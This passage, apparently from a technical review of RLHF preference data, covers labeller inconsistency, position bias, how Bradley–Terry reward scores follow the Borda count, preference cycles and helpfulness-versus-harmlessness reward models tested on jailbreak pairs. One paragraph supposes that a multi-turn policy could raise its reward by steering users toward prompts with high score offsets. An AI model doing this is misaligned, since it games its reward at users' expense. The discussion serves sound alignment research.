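These results all concern ratings, and Lichtenstein and Slovic's reversals suggest that comparisons may behave differently. HelpSteer2-Preference offers a partial check, because its labellers rated each response for helpfulness and then compared the two. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in ratings and the strength of the preference, which suggests that the two methods mostly agree. However, the labellers did both tasks in one sitting and may have wanted their answers to match. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, labellers still preferred one in 45.5% of cases. A comparison can pick up differences too small to change a rating, and labellers' judgements of such differences are presumably less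 stable.

### Choices that people defend after a swap

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether labellers notice when somebody reverses their choice. The method comes from a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, who asked people which of two faces they preferred and then secretly handed them the other one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave confident reasons for choices they had not made, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

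Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, Wu showed participants their chosen response on a new page and asked them to explain why it was better. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the rejected response instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), though they may have noticed others without saying so, and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none.

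One participant chose a response that mentioned the planet Venus in explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then displayed the other response, which claimed that Lucifer is itself a planet. The participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

The swap tests whether participants remember the text they chose and are willing to say that the page is wrong. It does not show that their original choices were arbitrary, since they made each choice before the swap, with both responses in front of them. Someone could choose a response for a good reason, forget its wording within a minute, and trust the website's record over their own memory.

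Wu's analysis of the written explanations supports this reading. In 69 of the 200 cases (34.5%), the explanation matched the response the participant had originally chosen, not the one on the page. These participants seem to have remembered their reasons even though they didn't report the swap. In another 42 cases (21%), the explanation matched the swapped text, and in 71 (35.5%) it was too vague to trace to either response. When Wu asked about the swaps afterwards, nine participants described them even though they had never objected to one. Language models did the initial coding of the explanations, so these counts are less certain than the count of objections.

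Wu argues that it makes no difference whether people failed to notice or noticed and kept quiet, because either way the false label enters the training data. This would be true if labelling software reversed people's choices. In ordinary data collection, the software records the choice when the labeller makes it, and forgetting it later does not change the label. The experiment is more troubling for datasets that include written justifications, such as HelpSteer2-Preference. If people can justify a response they rejected, a fluent justification is weak evidence of why they chose the one they did.

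Wu reports in passing that participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time (a kappa of about 0.12), which is better evidence of unstable choices. Wu used only pairs of short responses, and many preferences between them may have been too weak to stay the same when the labeller changed. Wu leaves retesting the same people to future work.

### Which response comes first

A labeller who is indifferent between two responses might favour whichever comes first, or whichever is freshest in memory. Wu describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and none of them mentioned position as a reason.

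Order has a much smaller effect in preference data, where the two responses are seldom identical. In HelpSteer2-Preference, labellers preferred the second response on 41.6% of pairs and the first on 36.5%. The remaining pairs averaged out to no preference. If order caused the whole difference of 5.1 points, it decided about one verdict in 40. Most of the difference, 3.7 points, comes from pairs where labellers only slightly preferred one response, which is where an irrelevant cue should matter most.

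Order may not be the cause. Wang and colleagues suggest that labellers might remember the later response better, but also that stronger models might have written more of the second responses. Labellers rated the second response as more helpful more often than the first, by a similar margin (39.3% to 33.9%). This is consistent with the second responses being better, but a labeller who remembers the later response more vividly could also rate it more generously.

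To separate the effect of order from that of quality, researchers have to show the same pair in both orders. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) did this with language models as judges in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, and designed a parallel test for people with 750 pairs drawn from 25 instructions. They count a judge as biased towards the first position if it chooses whichever response comes first in both arrangements. A judge who flips a coin will do this a quarter of the time, and will choose whichever comes second another quarter of the time. Inconsistent answers therefore show a position bias only if one position wins more often than the other; otherwise the judge may just be indifferent.

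In *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), native speakers of ten Indian languages compared answers from 30 language models. The researchers repeated about 2,000 comparisons with the answers in reverse order, and on average the verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time. They concluded that position had very little influence.

Individual labellers may have been less than 90% self-consistent, because three people judged each comparison and the majority decided, so one person's change of mind often made no difference. If there were no ties and each labeller independently found the better response 86% of the time, the majority would give the same verdict twice in about 90% of cases, but a single labeller would do so in only 76%. Labellers in this study could also declare a tie, so someone who was indifferent could give the same answer both times without favouring either position.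 Many comparisons must also have been easy, because the models ranged from some of the best available to some that handled these languages badly.

Order therefore seems to have a small effect on comparison data overall, and probably a larger one on close calls. Wording may sometimes matter more, since it moved a group's average rating by 15 points out of 100 for the reactor prompts. But a shift in average ratings is not directly comparable with a share of reversed choices, and wording had almost no effect on the average for the other two pairs. Order is also easier to deal with, because developers can randomise which response comes first so that any preference for a position cancels out, whereas labellers usually all see a prompt in the same wording.

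### Instructions, beliefs and the labeller's state

The question developers ask labellers and the way they display it can both affect the answer. Wu cites a 2025 paper by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, as evidence that simple changes to wording or display shift people's preferences. Labellers can also interpret the same instruction differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Both people could give the same answers every time they are retested, so high self-consistency does not show that labellers are judging the same quality.

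A labeller's beliefs about the system could also affect their answers. A labeller who thinks the model can look things up might trust a precise figure that a more sceptical labeller would mark down. This is conjecture, but such a belief would be hidden context, as the labeller's instructions are.

A labeller's condition might also affect the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesise that people who work under prolonged stress, or who read distressing material for hours, come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. They have no data from labellers. Their evidence comes mainly from content moderators, whose working conditions are known to cause psychological strain, and they acknowledge little direct evidence about people who compare responses.

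Their arithmetic shows why even a small effect of this kind would matter. Suppose that labellers give 20% of the labels under strain, and that strain raises the chance of choosing the more comforting response by 15 percentage points. The overall chance then rises by $0.2 \times 0.15$, or 3 points. A pair that would have split labellers evenly now splits them 53 to 47, which the Bradley–Terry model turns into a score difference of 0.12. Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't remove the difference, because the strain always pushes in the same direction.

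Shared conditions would also make the labels less informative than the same number of independent labels. If 1,000 labellers work in groups of 200 and the correlation between labels within a group is 0.1, their labels estimate the average only as precisely as those of about 48 independent people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose all these values for illustration, and nobody has measured the correlation among preference labellers.

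The hypothesis predicts that labellers will favour validating responses more strongly the longer they have worked with distressing content. It loses support if labels stay stable over time once researchers account for changes in topic, model and instructions. The main obstacle to testing it is that only the companies that employ the labellers have the necessary records.

### Whether inattention explains it

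Ghafouri and colleagues argue against a simpler explanation for these inconsistencies, that labellers are bored and do not read carefully. They say the inconsistencies persist among labellers who pass attention checks, though they give no figures for this, and that they depend on the content and wording of the prompt. If carelessness were the cause, developers would need to pay labellers more or screen them better, and could ignore the psychology of preference.

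By a rough estimate from the PluriHarms pairs, random answers can explain only about a fifth of the large gaps on the reactor prompts. Two random positions on a 100-point slider are more than 30 points apart 49% of the time, so about one labeller in ten would have to answer at random to produce the 5% rate of large gaps on the Goldman Sachs prompts. If the same labellers did so on the reactor prompts, they would account for about 5 percentage points of the 24% rate there.

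Skimming is harder to rule out, because careless reading and lack of knowledge would both produce large gaps on technical prompts and small gaps on easy ones. A labeller can see at a glance that a question about an executive's degree is harmless, but has to read a question about boron levels in a reactor carefully, and may still not understand it.

The classification of the 44 PRISM cases can't establish why labellers' scores changed either. Someone who scores a correct explanation of geocaching at 89 and then at 15 might have no preference about such explanations, or might not have read it the second time. The researchers acknowledge that their categories are interpretations, not observations, of what labellers were thinking.

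In 55.5% of the swap trials, Wu's participants gave explanations that drew on specific content from one of the responses, so they must have read that content. The 35.5% of explanations that were too vague to trace are more consistent with boredom.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found little sign that inconsistency was concentrated in particular people, as it should be if inattention caused it. Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in their inconsistency measure. Differences between themes accounted for more than four times as much of the variance as differences between labellers. Part of the difference between themes must come from the measure itself, since some themes contain a wider range of prompts than others, but a small group of careless labellers would have produced large differences between people.

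Inattention is probably one cause among several. Retesting actual comparisons would give firmer evidence, and Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that it would be cheap. They suggest repeating at least 5% of each labeller's items, with at least 20 other items in between. For a project with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, this would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. The 500 repeated labels would measure the labellers' overall self-consistency to within about four percentage points, enough to tell 63% from nearly 100%.

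## What one reward score makes of conflicting labels

A reward model usually can't distinguish conflicts between labels that come from taste, error, indifference or different instructions, but it still has to give each response a single score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, under idealised conditions, the scores from Bradley–Terry training rank responses by a voting rule called the Borda count.

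### Scores that follow the Borda count

In their model, the value of an option $a$ to a labeller is $u(a,z)$, where $z$ is the hidden context, which here includes random slips in the labeller's judgement. The labeller picks whichever option has the higher value given $z$. The reward model never sees $z$, so all it can learn from is $p(a,b)$, the share of labels that prefer $a$ to $b$. The Borda count of an option is the average of these shares over the $n-1$ other options:

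$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

According to the theorem, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, so $r(a) > r(b)$ exactly when $\mathrm{BC}(a) > \mathrm{BC}(b)$.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, a small change to any one score makes no difference. For the Bradley–Terry loss, this happens only when each option's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate, which is its Borda count. If we count an option's comparison with itself as half a win, an option with score $t$ has a predicted average of

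$$f(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} \sigma\big(t - r(c)\big)$$

This function is the same for every option and always increases with $t$, so an option with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the matching of averages to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this differs from majority rule. Applied to the goldfish poems, suppose two of five labellers rank the rhyming poem A first, the joking poem B second and the haiku C last. The other three rank C first, then A, then B. Majority rule would choose the haiku, because it beats each other poem by three votes to two. But all five labellers prefer A to B, and two prefer A to C, so A has a Borda count of 70% and C has 60%. A therefore gets the highest score.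 The fitted model predicts that A will beat C about 58% of the time, although only 40% of the labellers prefer A to C.

This result depends on poem B, even though everyone likes it less than A. If the developers had never sampled B, the only comparison would be between A and C, and C would score higher. So the ranking of two responses can depend on what else the language model happened to write. Halpern and colleagues point out that this is a practical problem because language models tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer. Adding paraphrases of one response can change the scores of the others, even though the paraphrases add no information about people's preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but developers must then decide what counts as close.

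Labellers can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the three who like the haiku claimed to prefer B to A, A's Borda count would fall to 40% and C would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that RLHF inherits this well-known weakness of the Borda count, although a labeller would need to know roughly how others were voting to exploit it.

The theorem assumes that developers choose pairs uniformly at random, that they have unlimited labels, and that each response can have any score regardless of the others. Halpern and colleagues relax the first assumption in their proof. If some responses appear more often than others, the scores follow a Borda count that gives those responses more weight.

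The assumption that each response's score can be set independently is harder to relax. A real reward model uses the same weights for every response, so changing its score for one response changes its scores for others. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Ge and colleagues for reward models that compute a weighted sum of fixed features of a response, with learned weights. Such a model can score response A below response B even when *every* labeller prefers A, because getting that comparison wrong lets it fit others better. This can't happen with independent scores, since a response that everyone prefers to another always has the higher Borda count. Later work extended the result to richer models, but these are existence proofs and don't show how often the failure happens in practice.

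Some developers also take a majority vote on each pair of responses before training. The reward model then ranks responses by how many of these votes they win (the Copeland rule) instead of by Borda count. This would put the haiku first.

### When the scores match average benefit

If labellers disagree about which response is best, a natural goal is to choose the one with the highest expected utility, which is its value averaged over the hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by expected utility if the deviations from each response's average value are independent and have the same distribution, and if even small differences in average value affect the odds of one response being preferred to another. Of two responses, the one with the higher average value is then more likely to be preferred to any third, so it has a higher Borda count.

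Careless labelling may come close to this condition. If everyone agrees about how good each response is but misjudges each one by a random amount, and these errors tend to be equally large for all responses, the votes split more evenly but the ranking of the responses stays the same.

The condition fails when people disagree much more about some options than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its number to everybody. An option at 0.8 or above was worth twice its number half of the time and nothing the other half, so its average value was still its number. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count rather than the average value. By the Borda formula, an option at 0.9 should score about the same as one at 0.4, although it is worth more than twice as much on average. This is because it loses to almost everything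 half of the time, and when it wins the other half, the size of its advantage doesn't count.

### The student who needs the grant

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American high school students apply to college. The company behind it asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, federal aid for students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and would rather read something else, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often.

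The paper gives no values for this, but suppose that 20% of users would gain 10 from the information and 80% would lose 1 by having to read past it. The expected utility of mentioning the grant is

$$0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = +1.2$$

compared with 0 for leaving it out. Yet 80% of the labels favour leaving it out, so a reward model fit to this pair scores the omission higher by $\ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4$, or about 1.39. The gap would be the same if the poorer students gained 1,000. A vote records which response someone prefers but not by how much, and the policy then learns from the resulting score.

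Another result in the paper explains the pattern when there are more than two options. The Borda count is equivalent to converting each person's value for an option to its percentile among all the options, then averaging the percentiles. A student who can't afford college without the grant and one who finds it mildly useful both rank it first, so it gets the same percentile from both. If values are roughly normally distributed, percentiles compress the extremes, and people with very strong preferences count for less than they would in an average of utilities.

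Changing the training method cannot fix this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove it with two imaginary populations choosing between an option worth 0 to everyone and a second option.

| | Value of the second option to half the people | Value to the other half | Average | Share who prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 3 | −1 | +1 | 50% |
| Second population | 1 | −3 | −1 | 50% |

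The second option is better on average for the first population and worse for the second population, but both populations produce the same labels. Any method that uses only these labels must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about at least one, even with unlimited data. Halpern and colleagues show that the problem remains if labellers choose probabilistically, as in the Bradley–Terry model, instead of always picking the option they value more.

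Ratings contain some of the missing information. With enough ratings that honestly report each person's utility, ordinary least-squares regression converges to the average utility, so mentioning the grant would score higher. This requires one person's 10 to mean the same as another's, and the repeated ratings in PRISM suggest that even one person's scale can shift. Averaging utilities also gives the most influence to people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

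Another approach is to collect more comparisons from each labeller and record which labeller made each one. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences in some simplified models, while one is not. Most reward models are trained as if every label came from the same person, which discards this information.

### Majorities that go in a circle

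A single labeller's cyclic preferences lead to equal scores for all three poems, as the introduction explained. A group can also produce a cycle, called a Condorcet cycle, even if each member is consistent. Suppose that one third of labellers rank the poems A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

Each poem wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so all three have a Borda count of one half. The fitted scores are therefore equal:

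$$r(A) = r(B) = r(C)$$

The reward model predicts even odds for every pair, as it would if everyone had chosen by coin toss, so someone who looked only at its scores would conclude that people don't care which poem they get. The training loss would hardly reveal the mistake, because it averages 0.693 per label with equal scores, and a model that predicted two to one for each pair would only lower it to 0.637.

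*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an exact test for whether scores can reproduce a set of vote shares: the log-odds of the shares, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, must sum to zero around every cycle. Here each step contributes $\ln 2$, so the total is about 2.08, and no scores can reproduce these shares exactly. Passing the test doesn't mean the scores measure what people would want on reflection. The paper gives the example of labellers who habitually favour familiar formats or concise answers, a habit that scores can represent.

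If the majorities in a cycle are unequal, the reward model can learn a misleading ranking. Suppose that 40% of labellers rank the poems A, B, C, 20% rank them B, C, A and 40% rank them C, A, B. A beats B with 80% of the vote, B beats C with 60%, and C beats A with 60%. The Borda counts, expressed as average vote shares, are 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B. The reward model therefore ranks A above C and C above B, although most labellers prefer C to A and B to C. Any ranking must contradict at least one majority in a cycle, but this one contradicts two because A's large win over B outweighs the narrower results.

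Liu and colleagues proved that, assuming no ties, some reward function can agree with every majority if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. They then simulated random mixes of the six possible rankings of three responses and found that about 6% of the mixes produced a cycle. They also proved that the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

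This proof is less worrying for reward models than it sounds. Its conclusion holds if there is a single cycle among three mediocre responses, even if everyone agrees on the best response. The proof also depends on an assumption about how labellers form their rankings. In the simpler case, every ranking is equally likely, so labellers share no tastes. As the number of labellers grows, the vote on each pair approaches 50–50, and the cycles consist of tiny majorities.

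In the more general case, called the Luce model, each response $i$ has a fixed weight $\lambda_i$, and labellers build their rankings by drawing responses one at a time with chances proportional to the weights. A labeller then ranks response $i$ above response $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, which is exactly the Bradley–Terry model with scores $\ln \lambda_i$. If the weights differ, a large enough population will have no cycles, so the cycles in the theorem come from asking a limited number of people. The constants in the proof depend on the number of labellers. The theorem is therefore good evidence that small panels will often produce cycles, but weak evidence about the preferences of a whole public.

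Liu and colleagues cite a study that found a cycle in real preferences, but they do not measure cycles among people comparing chat responses. The nearest figures come from language models acting as judges. For *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, researchers measured how often each judge's choices among three answers formed a cycle. The rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Random choices would form a cycle 25% of the time. These rates reflect inconsistency within a single judge, so they don't measure how often majority preferences would form a cycle when each person is consistent.

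### Learning the comparisons directly

Developers can preserve cyclic preferences by training a model to predict the outcome of each comparison instead of scoring each response. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one such design, the General Preference Model. It assigns a number to each ordered pair of responses, and the number changes sign when the responses swap places. These numbers don't have to sum to zero around a cycle, as differences between scores do, so the model can predict that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

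There is then no highest-scoring response for the policy to aim at. Nash learning from human feedback, which Liu and colleagues credit to researchers at Google DeepMind, turns the problem into a game between two policies. Each writes a response to the same prompt, and each tries to write the one that people are more likely to prefer. Leaving aside the KL penalty, training looks for the policy with the best result against its strongest opponent:

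$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a labeller prefers the response from $\pi$. In the two-to-one cycle, a policy that always writes A loses two thirds of the time to one that always writes C. The solution is a policy that writes each poem a third of the time, which wins half of its comparisons against any opponent.

The two methods can disagree sharply. In the unequal cycle, where the reward model ranks A first, the Nash solution produces C 60% of the time and A and B 20% each. It favours C because writing C is the easiest way to beat a policy that favours A, and B, the only poem that beats C, loses heavily to A.

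Nash learning preserves minority preferences only in certain cases, although it is sometimes presented as a way to preserve them. Liu and colleagues proved that the solution mixes several responses if and only if no single response beats all the others by a majority, which happens when majorities contradict one another. Otherwise, it overrides the minority. For the five labellers who were split between the rhyming poem and the haiku, it produces the haiku every time. In the grant example, it always omits the grant, because 80% of users prefer that.

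Nash learning has a better guarantee on average utility than unpenalised RLHF. Halpern and colleagues report that Gölz and colleagues compared the average utility each method achieves with the highest average possible. They assumed that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a labeller prefers one response to another with probability $\sigma(\eta d)$, where $d$ is the difference in utility and a larger $\eta$ means more decisive labellers. For large $\eta$, the best response can have about $\eta$ times the average utility of the one unpenalised RLHF selects in the worst case, and possibly more. For Nash learning, the worst-case ratio is about $\eta/2$, the best guarantee any method can give from one comparison per labeller. Typical losses could be much smaller.

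### What the prompt reveals

The results so far concern responses to a single prompt. A reward model also takes the prompt as input. If its scores are unconstrained and it has enough data, it can fit a separate ranking for each prompt, so it doesn't have to average over context that appears in the prompt.

Suppose that students in the grant example state their family's income in their first message. The labels for prompts from low-income students then favour mentioning the grant, and the labels for prompts from high-income students favour leaving it out. The reward model can learn both preferences because it can score responses differently for the two kinds of prompt. The labellers' preferences and their labels are the same as before, but the prompts now include the income information that was hidden.

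Most prompts give only partial clues. If we write $x$ for the prompt, the vote share that the reward model tries to reproduce is

$$p(a,b \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, p(a,b \mid x, z)$$

The reward score averages the votes over whatever the prompt doesn't reveal. Suppose that 60% of students who mention an evening job are from low-income families, compared with 20% of all users. For their prompts, 60% of the labels favour mentioning the grant, so mentioning it scores higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The other 40% of these students still get an answer they would rather not read.

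This can happen without the developers intending it. When Siththaranjan and colleagues first trained reward models on the original HH-RLHF labels, the models could distinguish prompts in the helpfulness collection from those in the harmlessness collection. The researchers therefore had to relabel half of the data to hide the instruction.

It is usually much harder to infer who gave a label. In the grant example, the person who writes the prompt also judges the responses, but many developers hire labellers to judge responses to prompts that other people wrote. When two hired labellers with opposite tastes judge responses to the same prompt, a reward model can't tell from the prompt which of them gave which label.

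A real reward model can use the context it is given, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee that it will learn to use all of it. Developers usually have only a few labels for each prompt, so the network has to learn from prompts that it treats as similar. If it doesn't learn to use the detail about the evening job, it will average over those students along with everyone else.

### No common scale across prompts

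Because labellers compare responses to the same prompt, their labels say nothing about how a good answer to one prompt compares with a good answer to another. To see this in the mathematics, take any reward function $r(x,y)$ and add an arbitrary amount $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$$

In the Bradley–Terry loss, $f(x)$ cancels:

$$r'(x,y_w) - r'(x,y_l) = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

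*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that every predicted probability stays the same. Therefore, no number of such labels can be used to distinguish the two functions.

Policy training can't tell them apart either. For a given prompt, the change adds $f(x)$ to the expected score of every policy, whatever that policy writes, so the best policy is still the best. The closed form for the optimal policy, which also underlies DPO, gives the same answer:

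$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

Adding $f(x)$ multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor, $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, which cancels.

For example, suppose a reward model gives the rhyming goldfish poem 0.85 and a careful answer to a medical question 0.30. These two scores can't be meaningfully compared, because adding 10 to the score of every answer to the medical question would reverse their order without changing the loss or the best policy. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the same point about whole subject areas. If labellers compare poems with poems and code with code but never poems with code, the data give no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

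A trained reward model produces specific scores, so something has to determine the offsets. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores to ensure that a best fit exists. If each response's score can be set independently, this penalty makes the scores for each prompt average exactly zero. A score of zero then means "average among the responses we sampled for this prompt", so an average answer to a dangerous request gets the same score as an average poem. In a real network, the offsets depend on the architecture and the details of training.

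Differences between scores are more meaningful, because adding $f(x)$ doesn't change them. But they measure how one-sided the votes are, which may have little to do with how much the choice matters. If 95% of labellers prefer a bulleted list to a paragraph, the difference in scores is $\ln 19$, about 2.9, more than twice the difference in the grant example.

The offsets can start to matter if training covers several turns of a conversation and adds up the scores, because the policy's reply then influences the user's next prompt. A policy could raise its total by steering users towards prompts with high offsets, although no labeller expressed a preference between those prompts. This resembles the concern about an agent steering towards whichever part of its objective yields more reward, except that here the difference in reward could be an accident of training. The problem doesn't arise when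 each prompt comes from a fixed set and the policy writes a single response.

### One ranking for each prompt

For a single prompt, one reward score gives the policy a coherent objective, because the scores always form a consistent ranking, however much the labellers disagreed. The cycle of preferences among the poems becomes a three-way tie, and the divided vote on the grant becomes a clear preference for leaving the grant out.

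The loss doesn't require the rankings for different prompts to be consistent with each other. If labellers preferred different poems depending on whether the user typed in capitals, a reward function could still match their labels perfectly. A policy trained on that function would in that sense have a single objective, but the objective would be little more than a list of what to do for each kind of prompt.

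Real networks don't learn a separate ranking for every prompt. A network that applies what it learns from one prompt to similar ones may end up much more consistent than the loss requires. How consistent it becomes depends on which differences between prompts it picks up.

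## Experiments on reward models trained on helpfulness and harmlessness labels

HH-RLHF is a good dataset for studying which differences between prompts a reward model picks up, because researchers know why its labels conflict. Labellers judged one half for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. If developers pool the halves without recording which half each label came from, the instruction the labellers followed becomes hidden context. The prompts may still reveal it, since people who want help with an essay write different things from people trying to provoke a model.

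### Pooling the labels as they are

Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on mixtures of 42,000 comparisons that ranged from all helpfulness labels to all harmlessness labels in steps of 10%. Models trained on only one kind of label did much worse than chance on the other kind, which means they usually preferred the wrong response. A refusal, for example, is usually the worse response to someone who wants an essay edited and the better response to someone planning a bank robbery.

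Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels could do well on both, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions of the two. When the researchers raised the weight on the harmlessness labels from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model and by 1.5% for the largest. They suggested that a mixed model may in effect classify the conversation first and then score the response by the matching standard. If so, the model learns both standards instead of averaging them. The accuracy figures are consistent with this idea, but they don't show how the network arrives at its scores.

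The drop in performance came from labels that reward opposite behaviour, not from learning two tasks at once. Large models trained on both HH-RLHF and labels for summary quality did as well on each as models trained on one alone.

### Hiding the instruction

So that the prompts would not reveal which instruction a labeller had followed, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons under the opposite instruction. Ordinary requests could then have harmlessness labels, and dangerous requests could have helpfulness labels. When GPT-3.5 followed the same instruction as the original labeller, the two agreed 63% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers at about the same rate, so GPT-3.5's labels were probably no noisier than another person's would have been.

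The researchers then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels and both together. They tested the resulting reward models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chat model into answering a request it should refuse. Each pair has one safe and one harmful response.

| Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons |
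|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The rate for the combined model is close to 28%, the midpoint of the other two. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to the Borda count. The result is consistent with their theorem, but most other ways of averaging two opposed standards would also produce a rate somewhere in between.

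The harmlessness-only model scored at chance on helpfulness, whereas Anthropic's had scored far below chance. The relabelling probably explains the difference, because many of the harmlessness labels now concerned ordinary requests, where the safer response is not usually the less helpful one. The relabelling also limits what we can conclude about HH-RLHF itself from the 25.1% figure, since a model trained on the original labels could have used the prompt to tell a jailbreak from a request for help.

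### Learning a range of scores

The same paper proposes a way to train on conflicting labels without knowing what caused the conflict. In distributional preference learning, the network describes each response by a range of possible scores. One version outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $s$, which define a normal distribution. Training treats each label as if someone had drawn one score at random for each response and chosen the higher, so the chance of preferring $a$ to $b$ is

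$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, does the same job as the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model.

An evenly split vote can mean that two responses have the same mean score or that one of them has a very wide spread. Comparisons with other responses help to distinguish these cases. Suppose a response with a mean of 0 is compared with a strong rival at 2 and a weak one at −2, each with a spread of 0.5. If the response's own spread is also 0.5, it beats the weak rival 99.8% of the time and almost never beats the strong one. If its spread is 4, it beats the weak rival only 69% of the time and the strong one 31% of the time. A wide spread therefore indicates that a response's success depends on something other than its rival's quality, such as the instruction the labeller was following, and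 collecting more labels would not narrow the spread.

The last step is to rank responses by the low end of their distributions. The researchers used the first percentile, which is $\mu - 2.33s$ for a normal distribution. One of their jailbreaks is a request for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The ordinary reward model scored the article above a refusal. The distributional model also gave the article a higher mean, but with a wider spread. To illustrate with invented numbers, an article with a mean of 1 and a spread of 1 has a first percentile of −1.33. A refusal with a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3 has a first percentile of −0.20, so it ranks higher.

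A second version of the method gives each response a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores. When responses were ranked by their mean scores, the harmful response ranked higher in 32.1% of the jailbreak pairs. Ranking by the first percentile instead lowered this rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. The same change lowered the normal-distribution version's rate from 30.5% to 20.3% and its accuracy from 68.4% to 66.4%. The ordinary combined model ranked the harmful response higher in 47 pairs. With first-percentile ranking, the ten-score version did so in 25 pairs and the normal-distribution version in 38, a reduction of nine that could be chance.

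The reason it works is less obvious than the stop-sign example suggests. Labellers disagree about refusals too, disliking them when judging helpfulness and liking them when judging harmlessness. The loss doesn't guarantee that the harmful answer will get the wider spread, though in these tests it evidently often did. Caution can also be the wrong response to disagreement. In the Pell Grant example, the 80% of students who would lose 1 by reading about the grant determine the low end, so ranking by the low end would still leave the grant out.

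Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the distributions to estimate how much of the variation in scores the visible text explains:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu] + \mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

In the normal version, this was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. In the ten-score version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The lower values for the combined labels in both versions are good evidence that the method can detect a conflict that isn't marked in the data. The levels are harder to interpret, since the two versions differ by 0.26 on the same helpfulness labels. The researchers trained the ten-score version with a small bonus for spreading out its probabilities, which would lower its values. And if the variance of the means covers responses to different prompts, part of it is arbitrary, because comparisons don't put different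 prompts on a common scale.

### Small reward models on the original labels

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, left the labels and the clues in the prompts unchanged. They started from six small language models, three versions of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. From each, they trained a helpfulness-only, a harmlessness-only and a mixed reward model with three random seeds each, for a total of 54 models. They tested these on 17 helpfulness tasks and 8 harmlessness tasks from RewardBench and two similar benchmarks.

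Their main measure, retention, starts from the items that at least one of the two single-objective models gets right, and asks what share of them the mixed model also gets right:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{|C_{\text{mixed}} \cap (C_{\text{helpful}} \cup C_{\text{harmless}})|}{|C_{\text{helpful}} \cup C_{\text{harmless}}|}$$

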